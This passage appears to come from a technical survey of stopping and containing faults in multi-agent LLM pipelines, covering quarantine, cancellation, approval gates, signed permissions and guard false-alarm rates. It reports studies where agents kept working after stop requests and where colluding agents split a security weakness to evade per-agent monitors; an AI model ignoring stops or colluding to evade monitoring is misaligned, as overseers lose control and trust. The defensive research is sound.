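| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 42 | 100% |
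| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block and resume | 6 of 18 | Not given |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: cheapest cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

A2A's narrow controls failed because other agents had read the bad data before the alert, and those agents caused every harmful effect that followed. A2A's and LangGraph's full halts prevented all of these effects but lost all the healthy work at risk. The only reported result for block-and-resume is that Airlock's cut kept 68 percentage points more work on matched runs.

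The number of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Airlock was clean in 30 runs where cancelling the faulty agent was not, and the reverse never happened. If each difference were equally likely to favour either method, the chance of all 30 favouring Airlock would be 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, which matches the published figure. But the three runs of each combination repeated the same plan and fault, so they were hardly independent. If repeated runs always agreed, there would be only ten separate differences and the chance would be 1 in 1,024, which is still convincing. The same correction leaves only four differences between Airlock and LangGraph's block-and-resume, with a chance of 1 in 16, which is much weaker evidence.

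The cancelled LangGraph runs caused no further effects, but this may not hold for every tool. *Stop Means Stop* found that tools running in separate threads could still cause effects after a cancellation.

### The same enforcement with different scopes

Airlock, A2A and LangGraph differ in more than the scope of their stops, so Zhan and colleagues also ran different strategies on Airlock's own runtime to isolate the effect of scope. They added 12 runs in which tainted agents took undeclared actions and started new tasks, bringing the total to 54.

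| What the stop covers | Clean runs (of 54) | Healthy work kept (median) | Control messages (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty agent's direct outputs | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| The faulty agent's outgoing links | 12 | 100% | 2 |
| The faulty agent's whole team | 15 | 99% | 1 |
| Every task downstream of the fault | 54 | 38% | 34 |
| Every protected type of effect | 54 | 65% | 7 |
| Tainted outputs and effects only | 54 | 94% | 7 |
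| Tainted outputs, effects and agents (full quarantine) | 54 | 83% | 12 |
| The cheapest cut | 54 | 100% | 26.5 |

Stopping everything downstream kept only 38% of the work because it relied on the workflow's plan, which shows which agents might read an output. Airlock records which agents actually read it, and this difference seems to explain most of the benefit. Holding only tainted outputs and effects, without pausing any agents or calculating a cut, was clean every time and kept 94% of the work.

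The gap between 83% for quarantine and 100% for the cut also overstates the cut's advantage. On matched runs, the cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than quarantine, with a 95% interval from 1.8 points less to 10.6 points more. It kept at least five points more in five of the 16 combinations with healthy work at risk, and at least five points less in two. The largest gain was 51.5 points and the largest loss was 30.9. The 100% is a median, so the cut could still have interrupted healthy work in some runs.

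When tainted agents spread the fault at the highest rate tested, the cut kept all the healthy work in ten runs of one workflow, while quarantine kept 54%. But in 1,860 simulated pairs of runs with spreading faults, the cut kept 0.76 percentage points less work than quarantine, although it was clean 0.91 points more often. The 46-point gain comes from one severe case, so a company shouldn't expect it from an ordinary fault.

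In simulation, a simpler rule held only the protected effects of tainted agents and let everything else continue. When faults didn't spread, it matched the cut's clean result in 839 of 840 runs. When faults did spread, it was clean 5.3 percentage points less often than the cut, because the tainted agents it left running tainted others. Also revoking those agents' ability to send anything out closed the gap.

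### Why narrow stops failed in the smart home

In the smart-home service, the assistant answers questions and controls the desk lamp. Once it has read the corrupted schedule, its shared memory taints every later turn. By the time of the late alert, this had affected 15 of the service's 81 tasks. Cancelling queued commands helps little at that point. Across Zhan and colleagues' late-alert tests, a stop could still have prevented 76 effects, but agents had issued the command for only one of them.

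The table gives averages over five runs. The "other devices" belong to an automation agent that never reads the schedule.

| Stop | Wrong lamp commands, early / late alert | Correct answers, early alert (of 45) | Tainted answers, late alert | Commands to other devices, late alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 0 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 0 / 13 | 45 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's links | 17 / 11 | 0 | 33 | 10 |
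| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 / 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Cheapest cut | 0 / 0 | 9 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule was the best response to an early alert. It prevented every wrong lamp command and left all 45 answers correct, because the assistant never read the schedule. Both Airlock responses averaged only nine correct answers, because each held the schedule in time in only one run out of five. After the late alert, blocking the schedule had no effect.

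This supports a narrow stop only when the guard acts before anyone reads the bad output.

No stop produced a correct answer after the late alert, because the false schedule was already in the assistant's memory. The cut let 32.6 tainted answers through because answers weren't among the protected effects. Quarantine is better where a wrong answer can do harm, even though it stops the assistant from answering.

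### Tests with language models

Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests with real language models, including GPT 6.1 sol, Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5. Agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar, and in most tests the researchers corrupted one booking. The model that read the corrupted booking accepted it every time. After the alert, agents issued 135 wrong lamp commands and announcements without containment, and none with either Airlock response.

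When the main planner read the false booking, quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the cut let the assistant answer five correctly. All 1,870 of the lamps' recorded changes matched a command in the system's log, and none of the 704 held commands had reached a lamp.

This is good evidence that Airlock can contain mistakes by real models in a small system. It is weaker evidence about the other stops, because here the researchers compared Airlock only with using no containment.

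A smaller trial suggests that tracing could stop more work when language models talk to one another freely. Three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity) revised a document and discussed it on a shared board while Airlock observed without intervening. One reviewer received an outdated version three times. Airlock marked 11 of the board's 22 entries as tainted, although only three writes contained the outdated text. It would have held only one pending post in each of the three incidents, but quarantine based on the same record could interrupt a lot of sound discussion.

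### Correct alerts and small systems

The comparison depended on correct alerts. In another 36 runs, the alert identified only a symptom, as if the guard had flagged the false payment without knowing about the invoice. Three strategies that trace taint started from that symptom, and 27 of the runs were clean. All nine failures occurred in the workflow with a faulty plan at the top, where tracing forward from one symptom missed the other branches that the plan had reached. The true source was second on Airlock's list of suspects in all 36 runs, so containing the first two suspects might have prevented the failures, but more healthy work would have been lost.

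Airlock's built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its resource limits, usually in about 0.2 seconds. They wouldn't catch the false invoice, which breaks neither limit.

Scale was a much bigger problem. In a stress test with 63 agents, only one of 22 runs was clean. Airlock typically made its first decision in less than half a second, but with 63 sites its coordinator read the sites' logs with a typical delay of 52 to 91 seconds, so harmful effects happened before Airlock could trace them. It still kept all its holds in place and never wrongly reported that it had contained the fault.

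The simulator predicted that every run with 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten runs on the real machines was. The simulator assumes that the coordinator sees each log entry immediately, so its 24,266 runs are weak evidence about large systems. The researchers put the limit of their prototype at roughly ten agents on three machines, which is enough for the invoice pipeline but far fewer than the roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident.

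Airlock's designers also designed the test and wrote the code that connected the workflows to A2A and LangGraph. They could have unintentionally chosen workflows that suit their system. They recorded their predictions before each set of runs, but in an internal log instead of a public registry.

The paper reports that several predictions failed. When faults spread, the cut was expected to be clean more often than the simple hold on tainted outputs and effects, but both were clean in every run. The limit set on the extra time for each handoff was three times A2A's, but in one measurement the handoff took 12.2 times as long. Total running time still stayed within 8.5% of A2A's, because the agents' own work took much longer than the handoffs.

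### Results from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the closest competing result in *From Spark to Fire*, which tested defences on teams of language models. They planted a false claim, often disguised as a compliance rule or a security warning, and measured how often a defence kept it out of the final output and how often the team produced a usable output without the error.

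| Defence | Error kept out | Usable result without the error |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% |
| AGrail, which monitors agents | 79% | 11% |
| CFG, which controls the links between agents | 76% | 16% |
| Xie and colleagues' system, fastest setting | 89% | 88% |
| Xie and colleagues' system, strictest setting | 94% | 93% |

AGrail and CFG often kept the error out by preventing the team from finishing, much like a full halt. This result is independent evidence for measuring harm and useful work separately. Xie and colleagues' own system splits messages into individual claims, checks them, and blocks or rolls back the unsupported ones. Reaching a safe result took an average of 150 seconds at the fastest setting and 218 at the strictest, compared with 92 for self-review.

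Blocking the source's direct outputs was clean in only three of 54 runs in Zhan and colleagues' table, which seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues' results. Those three clean runs are a poor measure of Xie and colleagues' full system. Zhan and colleagues attribute the strategy to *From Spark to Fire* but tested it as a response to an alert. Xie and colleagues' system checks messages throughout the run, so it can catch an error before the next agent reads it and catch it again if another agent repeats it.

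Timing also helps explain the weak result for cutting an agent's outgoing links, the method used by G-Safeguard. In one test, Wang and colleagues attacked a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents through tools. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 37% without G-Safeguard and 3% with it. They used G-Safeguard to check the agents after every round, and they scored the agents' answers. Zhan and colleagues cut the links only after an alert and counted effects outside the pipeline. Agents that had already read the bad output could still cause those effects.

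## Whether running work obeys a stop signal

The scope of a stop matters only if the work within it ends. Suppose the payer has already called its payment function when the guard raises its flag. The application cancels the run at 6 seconds and logs it as cancelled, but the payment function keeps running, and the money leaves the account at 8 seconds.

Developers can try to stop running work in four ways, each of which depends on something different.

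| Way of stopping | What it depends on | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A message asks the agent to stop | The model notices the message and complies | Everything, if the model ignores it |
| Code cancels the task | The running code reaches a point where it can be interrupted | A call that blocks until it finishes |
| The operating system kills the process | Someone has identified the right process | Requests that other services have already received |
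| An enforcement point refuses the effect | Every effect goes through that point | The computation, but not its effects |

In a forced kill, the operating system stops the program without its cooperation. But a supervisor program that restarts crashed processes may start the payer again. The kill also ends the notifier if it runs in the same process as the payer.

### Asking an agent to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to put a request where the agent will read it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often agents comply. In one test, an agent connected to a server to check its free disk space, and the server displayed a notice that prohibited automated access and asked AI agents to disconnect. In another, an agent was partway through a longer health check of the server when a message told it to halt.

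Without these messages, agents nearly always finished the task. With them, the results were:

| Model | Withdrew at login | Stopped mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested |

Llama has only three trials in the table because it never registered the notice in the other 17.

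Munirathinam concludes that requests work less well mid-task than at login. That fits the two OpenAI models, but Gemini complied more often mid-task (80%) than at login (55%). The tasks differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, and the models are now old. It is safer to conclude that compliance varies so much between models that developers have to measure it for each one, both at login and mid-task.

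An agent can also notice a stop request without obeying it. In 20 of the trials with OpenAI models, the request was at the end of a command's output, and no agent mentioned it. In another 20, it was a separate message in the conversation, which every agent acknowledged, but none stopped. In both cases, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the health check. Some wrote their summary first and only then noted that someone had asked them to halt.

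A milder notice contained a request for agents to acknowledge a warning and continue. No agent acknowledged the warning in 100 trials across the five models, so an operator who relies on such warnings might never learn that the server had issued one.

A stop request in tool output looks like a prompt injection to the model, so training a model to resist injected instructions may make it worse at obeying genuine stop requests sent this way. Anyone who can write to the tool's output can also forge a stop request.

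Code around the agent can act on the request instead. Munirathinam added an interceptor that scans every tool result for the halt marker and ends the agent's loop before the model's next turn. On a simulated task, it stopped all 120 runs across six models, whereas the same models stopped on their own in only 28 of 120. Of those 28, 20 were Gemini runs. The interceptor raised no false alarms in 60 runs without a halt.

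The perfect score shows only that the code works, since the model has no chance to refuse. The interceptor acts between turns, so it can't interrupt a payment function that is already running. It also accepts the marker from any tool result, so a malicious invoice containing the marker could halt the pipeline. A developer can prevent this by accepting stop signals only from a separate, authenticated channel.

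### Cancelling code that is already running

Most agent toolkits stop running tools by cooperative cancellation. In Python, an asynchronous function pauses when it waits for something like a server's reply, and the runtime can raise a cancellation error at that point. A synchronous function has no such points. Toolkits often run synchronous functions on a separate worker thread so that they don't block the rest of the program. If the run is cancelled, the program stops waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running.

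In *Stop Means Stop*, independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested whether small workflows without a language model kept producing effects after a stop. Each tool wrote one log entry to represent an effect, so the log showed whether the effect came before or after the stop. Khan counts a cancellation or timeout as sound only if the run has no further effects after the caller is told it has stopped.

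| Toolkit | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | Yes on a worker thread, no for asynchronous tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes on a worker thread, no for asynchronous tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes on a worker thread, no for asynchronous tools | No |
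| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Yes | Yes, before the caller learns of the timeout |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes, even for asynchronous tools | Yes |

Microsoft Agent Framework is the successor to AutoGen, a toolkit that Microsoft now only maintains. LangGraph's JavaScript version is worse at stopping running work than its Python version because JavaScript can't interrupt an asynchronous function from outside.

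Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments. Each is a yes-or-no result about what a toolkit permits, so the tests don't show how often late effects happen in real pipelines. Khan also collected 13 public reports of stop controls failing, two of them about cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. This confirms that the problem occurs outside the tests, but bug reports can't show how often it occurs.

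The timeout results show that toolkit designers can choose how to handle a tool that runs too long. LangGraph's Python edition and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so the test set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the tool kept running past it. CrewAI has a limit, but the caller has to wait for the late tool to finish, and by then the tool has taken effect. OpenAI's SDK does not allow its timeout on a synchronous tool. This is inconvenient, but the developer discovers the problem before the pipeline makes any payments.

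Code can also be written to check for cancellation. Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, delivers cancellations when a task sends a heartbeat, a regular message that it is still working. In Khan's test, a task without heartbeats still performed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. When the same task sent heartbeats, it received the cancellation and did not act. The payer would therefore check for a cancellation immediately before contacting the bank, though one could still arrive in the small gap between the check and the payment.

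### Work that continues during an approval pause

*Stop Means Stop* found a more serious fault in pauses for human approval, which are also a kind of stop. In all five toolkits with an approval step before an action, only the branch that asked for approval waited. Other branches in the same step kept running, and their actions took effect. A developer could reasonably take LangGraph's documentation to mean that the whole run waits, because it describes a pause as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". CrewAI has no approval step before an action, because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

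Suppose the payer's workflow has one branch that asks the finance manager to approve the batch and another that submits the payments. If both start in the same step, the payments can go out while the manager is still reading. Rejecting the batch then doesn't stop them, however quickly the manager responds.

To find out exactly which effects escape, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows with one approval each.

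| Position of the effect | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| Another branch, same step as the approval | 577 of 577 |
| Another branch, later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

A developer can therefore fix the invoice workflow by running the payments after the approval instead of in parallel with it. Any other action that needs approval also has to run after its approval.

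Language models can create this dangerous arrangement themselves by requesting several tool calls in one turn. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs across four models. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. The action took effect every time a model made parallel calls, because the test put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The rates come from three tasks chosen because they tended to produce parallel calls.

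More ordinary tasks gave different results. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude made 71 sets of calls that included an action needing approval. None of the 71 combined such an action with a harmless lookup, but nine of GPT-4o's 52 sets requested two or more changes in a single turn. When a task had two separate actions, such as releasing software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Paying a supplier and emailing a receipt is a similar task.

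### Refusing late effects at a gate

Khan's repair leaves the toolkits' cancellation as it is and prevents late work from having effects. SoundGate is a separate program that every tool must ask for permission before it changes anything outside the pipeline. Each request names the run and carries a key that identifies the particular effect. SoundGate then checks, in this order:

1. If the run has been cancelled, it refuses.
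2. If it has already released the same effect, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the request until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect, and the tool carries it out.

In the invoice example, the payment function is still running at 8 seconds, two seconds after the cancellation. It requests permission to pay from SoundGate, which denies the request at the first check. The function may keep computing, but it doesn't contact the bank. A hold applies only to the effect in question, so other branches can keep reading documents and preparing work.

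With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs with language models had an effect during the pause. SoundGate also blocked every failure that the tests had found in the six toolkits. In a small trial on τ-bench, it let through all 20 legitimate changes that agents submitted for immediate approval, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

Like Airlock's gateway, SoundGate can stop only the effects that go through it. The developer has to route each tool through a wrapper of about 20 lines of code, and finding all the tools in a large program is harder than wrapping them. If the developer forgets to wrap the email tool, emails will still go out after a cancellation, without any error.

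Network restrictions make such an oversight less dangerous. If the operating system lets the tools' processes connect only to SoundGate, a forgotten email tool can't reach the mail server and fails with an error, which the developer will probably notice the first time the tool runs. Tools that act through shared files or other programs on the same machine need separate restrictions. Khan tried three local channels, and a test tool bypassed the gate through all of them without these restrictions but through none with them. The restrictions use Linux features, so other operating systems need their own.

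SoundGate can't recall an effect it has already released. If it releases the payment at 5.9 seconds and the cancellation arrives at 6 seconds, the payment goes ahead. It also treats each stage of a longer transaction separately. If a payment service first reserves money and then collects it, a stop between the two stages prevents the collection but leaves the money reserved.

Random testing during development showed that SoundGate, despite its small size, could release the same effect twice if a tool resubmitted a held request with the approval requirement switched off. Khan fixed this and then checked the rules with several formal methods, but a developer who writes a similar gate should expect similar faults.

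### Revoking an old execution before its work ends

A language model's output can also arrive after a stop. The model usually runs on a separate server, which may still have text to deliver and calculations under way when the application aborts a request. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Across 18 aborted requests, the receiving programs got 170 tokens after the request should have stopped, or about nine per request. Nine tokens could be enough to complete an account number in a payment instruction.

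The Retire system separates the right to publish output from the computation that produces it. Each execution has a version number, which the server checks both when it starts the work and when it delivers output. As soon as the application replaces or cancels an execution, that version loses the right to publish. The old computation can take longer to stop because its output will no longer reach the application.

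Suppose the guard flags an invoice while the planner's model is still writing the payment batch, and the pipeline needs a new batch without that invoice. Retire makes this change in five stages.

1. It makes the new version current, so the server discards any waiting text from the old one.
2. It prevents the old version from starting more work and waits for a safe point in the work under way.
3. It finds the part of the old computation that the new version can reuse.
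4. It starts the new version from there.
5. It frees the old version's remaining memory in the background.

The reusable part ends where the old and new prompts first differ. If the bad invoice is in the old prompt but not in the new one, nothing computed from the invoice carries over. That protection depends on the application building a clean prompt. If an earlier note in both prompts also contains the false account number, Retire will reuse it.

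The order of the stages also saves time. Aborting a request and starting again takes

T(abort) = T(tail) + T(full),

where T(tail) is the wait for the old work to reach a point at which the server can stop it, and T(full) is the time to process the whole new prompt. With Retire, the time is

T(Retire) = T(safe) + T(align) + T(suffix),

where T(safe) is the wait for an earlier safe point, T(align) is the time to find the reusable part, and T(suffix) is the time to process only the rest of the prompt. In one case with a long prompt, the replacement on the unmodified server waited 3.21 seconds for the old work to reach a stopping point. In paired tests, Retire reduced the time from the change to the new version's first token by a median of 17.1%.

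Zhang and colleagues work for NVIDIA and tested their own system. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, Retire published no output from replaced versions. But its protection ends when the text leaves the server. If the payer has already received a complete payment instruction and called its payment function, revoking the model's version doesn't affect the payment. Retire is therefore useful alongside a gate for tools, but can't replace one.

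The speed advantage matters less for a plain stop, since nothing has to start afterwards. The first stage is still useful because it can discard the waiting text before the old work finishes.

### Signed permissions for each task

A pipeline can also stop an agent by withholding permission for its next action. In the four-agent pipeline that Safin and colleagues tested, the executor acts only if a request carries a token, a short piece of data signed with a secret key. Each token is for one task, specifies what the action may touch, and can be used only once. In the invoice pipeline, a payer that ignored a request to stop would still need a new token for every payment, so the company could stop it by issuing no more tokens.

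The signature shows that someone with the key issued the token, but not that the action is allowed. Safin and colleagues tested this difference by giving the key to the attacker who had replaced the reviewing agent, then trying each combination of controls.

| What the executor checked | Result against an attacker with the key |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Every unsafe action went through |
| The token | No better than checking nothing |
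| A separate policy | No unsafe action went through |
| The token and the policy | No unsafe action went through |

This part of the study ran each combination only once, but the mechanism explains the result. An attacker with the key can sign a valid token for anything, so only the policy check can block them. The study didn't measure how well tokens work against an attacker without the key, but in that case they should prevent approvals from being forged or reused, which the policy check alone might not do.

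For stop signals, this means the agents should not have access to the signing key, and the executor should check more than the signature. A token signed one second before the guard's flag still has a valid signature afterward. When the executor acts, it therefore also has to check whether someone has stopped the run, just as Airlock's gateway rechecks permissions when it commits a payment.

### Who may issue and lift a stop

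If an attacker forges a release, the company may lose money for good, whereas a forged stop may make 40 suppliers wait. It therefore makes sense to let several parties issue a stop, such as the guard, a timer or any member of the finance team, but to let only a few people lift one.

SoundGate requires proof of identity for both approvals and rejections. Each decision carries a code calculated from a shared secret, the run, the effect's key and the answer. When Khan sent forged approvals and rejections without the secret, SoundGate refused them all. A command to cancel a whole run needs the same protection, because a forged one could interrupt every payment in the batch.

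Any program that can use the shared secret to sign a rejection can also sign an approval, so a hijacked timer could release payments that it was only supposed to stop. Separate keys for stopping and releasing would fix this. They wouldn't help if someone took over the finance manager's account, because SoundGate couldn't tell that person's approvals from the manager's.

The developer should calculate the effect's key from all the payment's details, including the account number, so that the approval applies only to the exact payment the manager saw. SoundGate then treats an altered payment as a new one that needs its own approval.

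Repeating an old message should also not be enough to lift a stop. In SoundGate, a cancelled run stays cancelled, and a rejected effect stays rejected even if a valid approval arrives later, so a delayed or copied approval can't revive the old run. If the guard raised a false alarm, the company has to start a new run to pay the suppliers, which is less convenient than resuming the old one.

### When a stop signal gets lost

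The sender can't assume that a stop signal has arrived, so it needs an acknowledgement and has to resend the signal if none comes. Resending should be harmless, as it is in SoundGate, where rejecting the same effect a second time changes nothing.

The company also needs the acknowledgement to come from the point where payments happen, because the program that manages the run can report a cancellation before the work has stopped. In Khan's cancellation tests, the toolkit reported that the run had been cancelled while a tool was still working. Airlock's sites provide the kind of confirmation the company needs.

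Zhan and colleagues accept those confirmations without authenticating them, because they assume that a site may crash or lose its connection but won't send false ones. An attacker who took over a site could confirm a stop that the site never applied. Pipelines that cross organisations therefore need authenticated confirmations. Zhu and Wang's design for revoking agents' authority includes them.

Resending a stop signal doesn't help if the connection is down. Setting permissions to expire, as with short-lived credentials, still works in that case. Airlock gives each site a lease that the coordinator has to keep renewing. If the lease runs out, the site holds all new and pending effects, even if it never received the stop signal.

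How short the lease has to be depends on the deadline. In the invoice example, suppose the coordinator stops renewing leases when the guard raises its flag at 5 seconds. It could have renewed the payer's lease just before that, so in the worst case the lease blocks the payment due at 8 seconds only if

5 + T + δ < 8,

where T is the length of the lease and δ is the largest difference between the clocks at the two sites. If the clocks differ by at most 0.2 seconds, the lease has to be shorter than 2.8 seconds. The coordinator then has to renew it more often than that all day, and a three-second network fault would interrupt honest payments too. A company might accept this for large payments but use a longer lease for status emails.

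Requests for approval can also expire. Khan added a timer that rejects a held effect if nobody decides within a set period. In the test, the limit was half a second, and SoundGate refused a genuine approval that came after it. The finance manager would need much longer, but the same rule would keep an approval given on Monday from releasing a payment whose time limit ran out the previous Friday.

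A program can also receive a stop signal, acknowledge it and then lose it in a crash. If SoundGate kept its list of cancelled runs only in memory, a late payment could get through after a restart. It therefore has an option to write each cancellation to disk before acknowledging it. Khan tested this option by forcibly killing the program during a run and restarting it. SoundGate still blocked effects from the cancelled run and released new, legitimate ones.

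## False alarms, missed attacks and guards that give no verdict

A reliable stop also takes effect when the guard raises a false alarm. If the guard flags a legitimate invoice, the enforcement point refuses the payment, just as it would for a fraudulent one. A reliable stop is therefore only as useful as the guard's flags are accurate, and a pipeline with many handoffs gives the guard many chances to be wrong.

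### Why most halts can be false alarms

Suppose each run has ten checks, each check raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one check halts a clean run is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%,

where f is the false-alarm rate per check and n is the number of checks.

Suppose also that attackers target one run in 1,000, and that the guard catches 90% of attacks. In 100,000 runs, the results are:

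| | Attacked runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | 90 | about 9,550 |
| Not halted | 10 | about 90,350 |

Only about one halt in 107 is correct, even though each check clears 99% of harmless messages. At two minutes per halt, a person would need about 320 hours to review them all. For half the halts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one check in 100 to about one in 11,000.

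The share of halts that are false depends heavily on how common attacks are. If attackers targeted one run in ten, the same guard would produce 9,000 correct halts and about 8,600 false ones. A guard that is nearly useless on invoices from known suppliers could therefore work well on a public inbox, where attacks are more common.

Halting can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. If each attack would cost the company £12,000, the 90 correct halts save £1.08 million, which outweighs the cost of the false halts if each costs less than about £113. Delaying a batch of supplier payments by an hour probably costs less. The larger risk is that staff who see 106 false alarms for every real one stop checking properly and release a real attack.

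The 9.6% figure also holds only if the ten checks make mistakes independently. If they all inspect the same invoice, one odd phrase can trigger ten flags but only one halt. If the checks always agree, only 1% of clean runs halt. The rate in a real pipeline is probably between 1% and 9.6%, so a company should measure false alarms per run as well as per check.

### What a second guard changes

A company could add a second guard and halt the run only if both flag the same message. Suppose the second guard has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent.

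| The run halts if | Correct halts | False halts | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first guard flags a message | 90 | about 9,550 | 10 |
| Both guards flag the same message | 81 | about 100 | 19 |
| Either guard flags a message | 99 | about 18,190 | 1 |

Requiring both guards to agree removes nearly all the false halts, but the company misses nine more attacks. The second guard adds little computation because it only inspects the messages the first has flagged, about 1% of the total. It can therefore be a slow reasoning model even if the first guard has to be fast. Halting when either guard raises a flag makes sense only where a missed attack is far worse than a false halt.

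These figures assume that the two guards make errors independently, which is unlikely if they are similar language models. Such models have been trained on much of the same text, often have similar instructions, and read the same message. A legitimate invoice that says "our bank details have changed, please update your records" could trigger false alarms from both. If the second guard confirms half of the first guard's false alarms, requiring agreement leaves about 4,880 false halts instead of 100. Missed attacks can overlap in the same way. If the second guard misses eight of the ten attacks that the first missed, halting on either flag leaves eight missed attacks instead of one.

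A developer can test for this with a set of harmless messages. If each guard wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 messages and their mistakes are independent, both should flag about one message. If both flag the same 50, the second guard adds much less than the table suggests. A language model and a lookup in the supplier register are more likely to make different mistakes than two language models are, because the lookup doesn't use the invoice's wording.

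### Inspecting one action or the whole history

A guard that inspects one action at a time might miss an attack that would be obvious from the agent's earlier steps. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of GPT-5.4 agents fixing several faults in a shared program. In the attack runs, one agent had secret instructions to add a security weakness while doing its normal work.

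The researchers compared two guards, both running on GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than the agents used. The monitor received only the current message or tool call. The guardian also received everything the same agent had written before. Each gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the system blocked the action if the score reached a threshold. Each setting had 50 attacked tasks and 50 harmless ones.

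| Guard | Threshold | Attacks that succeeded | False blocks in the harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 0 |
| Monitor | 0.5 | 12% | 27 |
| Monitor | 0.8 | 20% | 10 |
| Monitor | 0.9 | 30% | 3 |
| Guardian | 0.5 | 12% | 31 |
| Guardian | 0.8 | 24% | 5 |
| Guardian | 0.9 | 32% | 4 |

Both guards were useful, but the history made no clear difference. With 50 tasks, a result of 12% has a 95% interval from 6% to 24%, so the test could have missed a moderate advantage for either guard. The thresholds mattered more. Raising the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removed nearly all the false blocks but let through two and a half times as many attacks.

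At the lowest threshold, the monitor's 27 false blocks fell in 14 of the 50 harmless tasks. Halting the run at the first flag would therefore have stopped 28% of the harmless tasks. A false-alarm rate of 1% per check would stop the same share of tasks after about 33 checks, a plausible number for a long coding task. But the system blocked only the flagged action, and the agents found another way to continue. They fixed 52.0% of faults with the monitor and 55.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. A guard with this many false alarms can therefore be acceptable if it blocks single actions but unacceptable if it halts runs.

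The compromised agents could also try again after a block, yet their success rate fell by 60 percentage points. But the attacks followed fixed templates, and Hagag and colleagues warn that the results probably overstate how well the guards would do against an attacker who adapts.

Neither guard helped when two agents worked together on an attack. Each agent wrote one half of a security weakness, and neither half was dangerous alone. These attacks succeeded in 30% of tasks without a guard, 30% with the monitor and 34% with the guardian. The guardian keeps a separate history for each agent, so the two halves were in different histories. This is probably why its extra information didn't help.

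The invoice pipeline could have a similar problem if one agent adds a new account to the supplier register and another pays it because it is listed there. A guard that checks each step separately may find nothing wrong. The company would need a check that covers both steps, such as a rule that nobody can pay an account on the day an agent added it.

The two guards' equal scores are also consistent with the warning about similar models, though they don't prove that both guards missed the same attacks. A company that runs both guards on the same small model still shouldn't count them as two independent checks.

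### A perfect score without a false-alarm rate

Some studies report only how many attacks a guard stopped. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences on applications built with ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, which were already old models. In one, a coordinator classified the user's request before the main model received it. In another, a guard agent checked the main model's answer before the user received it. The third was a simple filter with fixed rules.

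Without a defence, 55 of 200 attacks succeeded, compared with none of 200 with any of the defences the researchers used. They conclude that their pipelines keep full functionality for harmless requests, but they report no harmless test set or false-alarm rate. A guard that blocked everything, like the perplexity filter in ChannelGuard's tests, would have scored just as well.

The simple filter's rules came from patterns in the same 55 attacks that the researchers used for testing, which gave it an advantage. It did as well as the two designs with guard agents, so the test was too easy to show whether those designs are better than a list of known phrases.

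Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless examples. If a guard raises no false alarms on 300 harmless messages, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. ChannelGuard's test used 30 harmless questions, a tenth as many. The invoice example needs a rate below roughly one in 10,000, and showing that would take about 30,000 messages. The easiest source is a company's own records, as long as someone has checked that the messages were harmless.

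### Rules that refuse legitimate work

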